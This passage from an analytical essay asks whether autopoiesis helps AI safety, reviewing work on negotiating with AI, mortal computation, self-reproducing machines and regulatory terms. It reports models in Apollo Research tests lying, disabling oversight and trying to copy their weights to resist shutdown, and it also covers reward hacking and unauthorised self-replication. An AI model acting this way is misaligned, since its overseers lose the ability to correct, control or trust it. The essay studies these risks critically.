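The definition is useful mainly because it concerns organisation rather than material. Bianchini therefore sees no obstacle in principle to an artificial version, perhaps even on ordinary computers. He recommends that researchers take more inspiration from chemistry and points to "chemical AI", in which chemical systems carry out logical operations or imitate neurons. However, a liquid that performs a logical operation need not make any of its own ingredients. Bianchini says this research is far from conclusive.

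He also suggests that the concept might help people understand neural networks, whose results are hard to trace to particular components. One can follow every particle in the simulated cell of 1974, but only because the model is so simple. The bacterium with a minimal genome also produced itself, yet the biologists who made it did not know what 149 of its 473 genes did. A self-producing AI system might therefore be just as hard to understand as today's networks.

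Bianchini's discussion of ants shows a more modest way the concept could be useful. He says an ant colony can be considered autopoietic in many respects, including its network structure and chemical signals, even though it has no distinct boundary. The word is useful here only if it means more than that ants coordinate by smell. A colony also raises new workers, who then raise others, so unlike a parliament, it makes its own members. Programs modelled on ant colonies usually copy the signals but not the raising of workers, because the programmer creates all the "ants". Asking what the colony produces would reveal this omission.

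### Whether people would have to negotiate with AI

Some writers draw conclusions about safety from ideas close to autopoiesis. In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, Morris (2025) argues that people will not be able to contain a sufficiently intelligent AI system and will therefore have to negotiate an agreement with it.

Morris holds that any intelligent system needs autonomy, new knowledge and continued existence, and that each depends on the others. Morris concludes that a system with goals will protect all three, and that trying to suppress them may teach it to deceive people. This account of autonomy relies on "constraint closure", the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for the way a cell's reactions maintain the structures that constrain them, such as the membrane.

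Closure is a close relative of autopoiesis, but it does not carry over easily to AI. Morris says AI systems keep updating the internal representations that define their boundaries. Updating a representation is more like editing a memory than making a membrane. Even real closure does not prevent outside control. Morris credits trees with autonomy and self-preservation, yet foresters decide which ones to fell.

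The argument depends on a different premise, which Morris takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, and staying in existence is one of them. An agent that has to finish a report by Friday will fail if someone shuts it down on Thursday, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down. This reasoning applies whether or not the agent made its own parts.

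Morris's evidence supports Bostrom's premise better than it supports closure. In tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, several models lied, disabled oversight or tried to copy their weights elsewhere. One was particularly persistent after researchers told it to pursue its goal at all costs and let it discover a planned shutdown. The instruction may explain much of that persistence. Either way, models that did not make their own parts showed the behaviour that Morris attributes to autonomy.

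For Morris's conclusion to follow, a system that wants to resist control must also be capable of doing so, and people must still have something to bargain with. Morris argues that a rational system could not ignore a valid reason to negotiate. But a supermarket chain can rationally refuse to negotiate with a corner shop whose customers it expects to win anyway.

Morris expects an advanced system to free itself from power grids and scarce materials. People would then have less to offer or withhold, so greater self-production would weaken their bargaining position. Morris could answer that planets full of interacting minds are rare and produce valuable information, which gives the system a reason to keep people around. That might be true, but it depends on what the system values, which autopoiesis does not determine.

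### Whether a machine has to be mortal to care

The philosopher Alex Kiefer worries about systems that behave as if they shared human values but do not value anything. Kiefer argues in *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) that present AI systems cannot care about anything because they are not alive, and that real motivation requires "mortal computation", in which the software cannot outlast its hardware.

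He starts from theories in which living things tend to keep many possibilities open, within limits that their structure imposes. One such theory measures an agent's "empowerment" as follows:

I = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about where the agent will end up, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows which action it took.

If a robot at a crossroads chooses each of four exits equally often and always reaches the one it chose, H(S) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and H(S|A) is 0, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If its steering broke and every command led to a random exit, both terms would be 2 bits and its empowerment would be 0. Its empowerment would also be 0 if it had nowhere to go.

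A programmer could give this score to an ordinary digital robot as a goal, but Kiefer says that would not be enough. A digital chip treats a range of voltages as the same 1 or 0, so it discards small physical fluctuations, and a fluctuation large enough to change a bit would be an error. He argues that in living things such fluctuations help produce the behaviour. He concludes that a digital agent has goals only in the sense that someone has written them down.

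Kiefer's argument therefore depends on a premise about how physical fluctuations produce behaviour, and that premise does not follow from autopoiesis. Robots that made all their own parts from ore, including their digital processors, would be self-producing, but by Kiefer's argument they would still lack desires. An analogue chip that used its own electrical noise to make decisions might come much closer to meeting his condition, even if it were made in a factory. Jaeger, by contrast, makes self-production a prerequisite for agency. Kiefer also uses "life" broadly enough to include fire, which makes no membrane.

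The premise is open to doubt. Theories like empowerment describe a pattern in behaviour, and a digital computer can calculate that pattern. Some digital devices also take random numbers from physical noise, so fluctuations can affect what a program does. Kiefer could reply that a program only receives the noise as an input, whereas in an organism the noise is part of what drives the action. Settling the matter would require showing that this difference affects whether a system has desires, not just how it works.

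Kiefer thinks his account predicts failures such as reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot might switch off its camera so that it no longer registers any mess. But he also asks how far the problem is specific to AI. Humans are living systems, and they do something similar when they take a drug to feel successful.

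Even if Kiefer is right about caring, a machine that cared would not necessarily be trustworthy. A guard dog cares about its owner and may still bite the postman. Kiefer acknowledges that motivated machines might be self-interested, though he thinks people could then try to teach them values, as they do with children. People also trust a lift, which cares about nothing, because engineers have tested it and it has a brake. An agent that meets new situations is much harder to test, but making it mortal would not remove that difficulty.

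### Whether simple machines could spread like weeds

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) concludes that the danger lies in machines that seek energy and reproduce, however unintelligent they are. He calls them "biodigital agents". Of the paper's conclusions, this one looks the most biological. He argues that intelligence alone does not motivate a machine to do anything, and that bacteria and slime moulds acted in their own interests long before any animal could think.

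Hossaini defines a biological agent as an "autocatalytic" system that can reproduce and capture energy for its metabolism. But in different passages he uses "autocatalytic" to mean producing the compounds that a metabolism needs, fuelling oneself, making one's own replacements, or seeking energy directly from the environment. The substitution test works as well on this word as on "autopoietic". A solar-powered weather station, for example, takes energy directly from its environment but doesn't make its own replacements.

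The ambiguity affects his proposals. He wants engineering standards that limit machines' ability to seek energy directly from the environment. Such a rule might cover the weather station but miss a program that spread across other people's computers, since the owners would be paying for the electricity. His proposed energy audits suit software better, because unexplained power use in a data centre could reveal an unauthorised program.

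Hossaini argues that these machines are dangerous because they spread and are hard to remove. Self-production would make them harder to remove, because nobody could stop such a machine by refusing to sell it parts. But Maturana and Varela left reproduction out of their definition, and a single machine that maintained itself forever would not spread. Hossaini compares his machines to the smallpox virus, among other invaders, but he notes that viruses reproduce only in living cells, so smallpox spread disastrously without producing itself.

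Hintze provides some evidence about reproduction in software. He used tiny language models, the first of which had about 1.2 million parameters. Each model could write out a short program, which he calls its genome. A surrounding system, "the box", ran the program, which trained a new model to write the same program. Because a model's output is partly random, the program it wrote sometimes contained errors, which acted as mutations.

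In each of three generations, Hintze took 20 genomes from one model. The number of exact copies was 14, 15 and 14, and every mutation in the rest was lethal. One mutation, for example, made the program save the new model under a name that the box did not look for. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores, so that some mistakes would do no harm. A mutation in a comment passed to all 20 of one model's offspring.

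Hossaini wrote that computer viruses do not mutate spontaneously, as far as anyone knows, but could become dangerously unpredictable if they did. Hintze's models do mutate, and selection improved them. They also depend completely on the box, which supplies the computer and carries out every step. Software can therefore reproduce and pass on traits without producing any of its own hardware.

The experiments give less reason to expect large models to spread in this way soon. Hintze found that teaching a large model's abilities to a new one remains technically and economically infeasible. Copying the weights is easy, but a model that spread only through exact copies would not evolve, because the copies would not vary. He adds that the cost of running a current large model would make its secret spread easy to detect. Better hardware could change that, so it makes sense to monitor unauthorised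 copying and computer use whether or not anyone considers the software alive.

### The terms that laws and company policies use

Rules about AI need terms that an inspector can apply. "Autopoietic" does not appear in the European Union's 2024 AI Act, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, or the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to Hossaini, the engineering body IEEE uses the term "autonomous and intelligent systems".

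The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy", meaning some independence from human involvement. This is close to behavioural autonomy. For high-risk systems, the Act separately requires that people be able to intervene in their operation or stop them. It also mentions the risk that general-purpose models might copy themselves or train other models. A provider can therefore be asked about each of these without anyone deciding whether its system produces itself.

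California's law addresses control more directly. It lists a model evading the control of its developer or user among the catastrophic risks that developers must consider. This applies whether the model runs on its own computers or on someone else's.

OpenAI's framework treats "AI self-improvement" and "autonomous replication and adaptation" as separate categories of risk. For self-improvement, one sign of the most serious level is a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. This criterion concerns speed, so a company could meet it while people still built its data centres. If the company called its model autopoietic, a regulator would still have to ask how fast the model improves, whether it can copy itself and who can switch it off.
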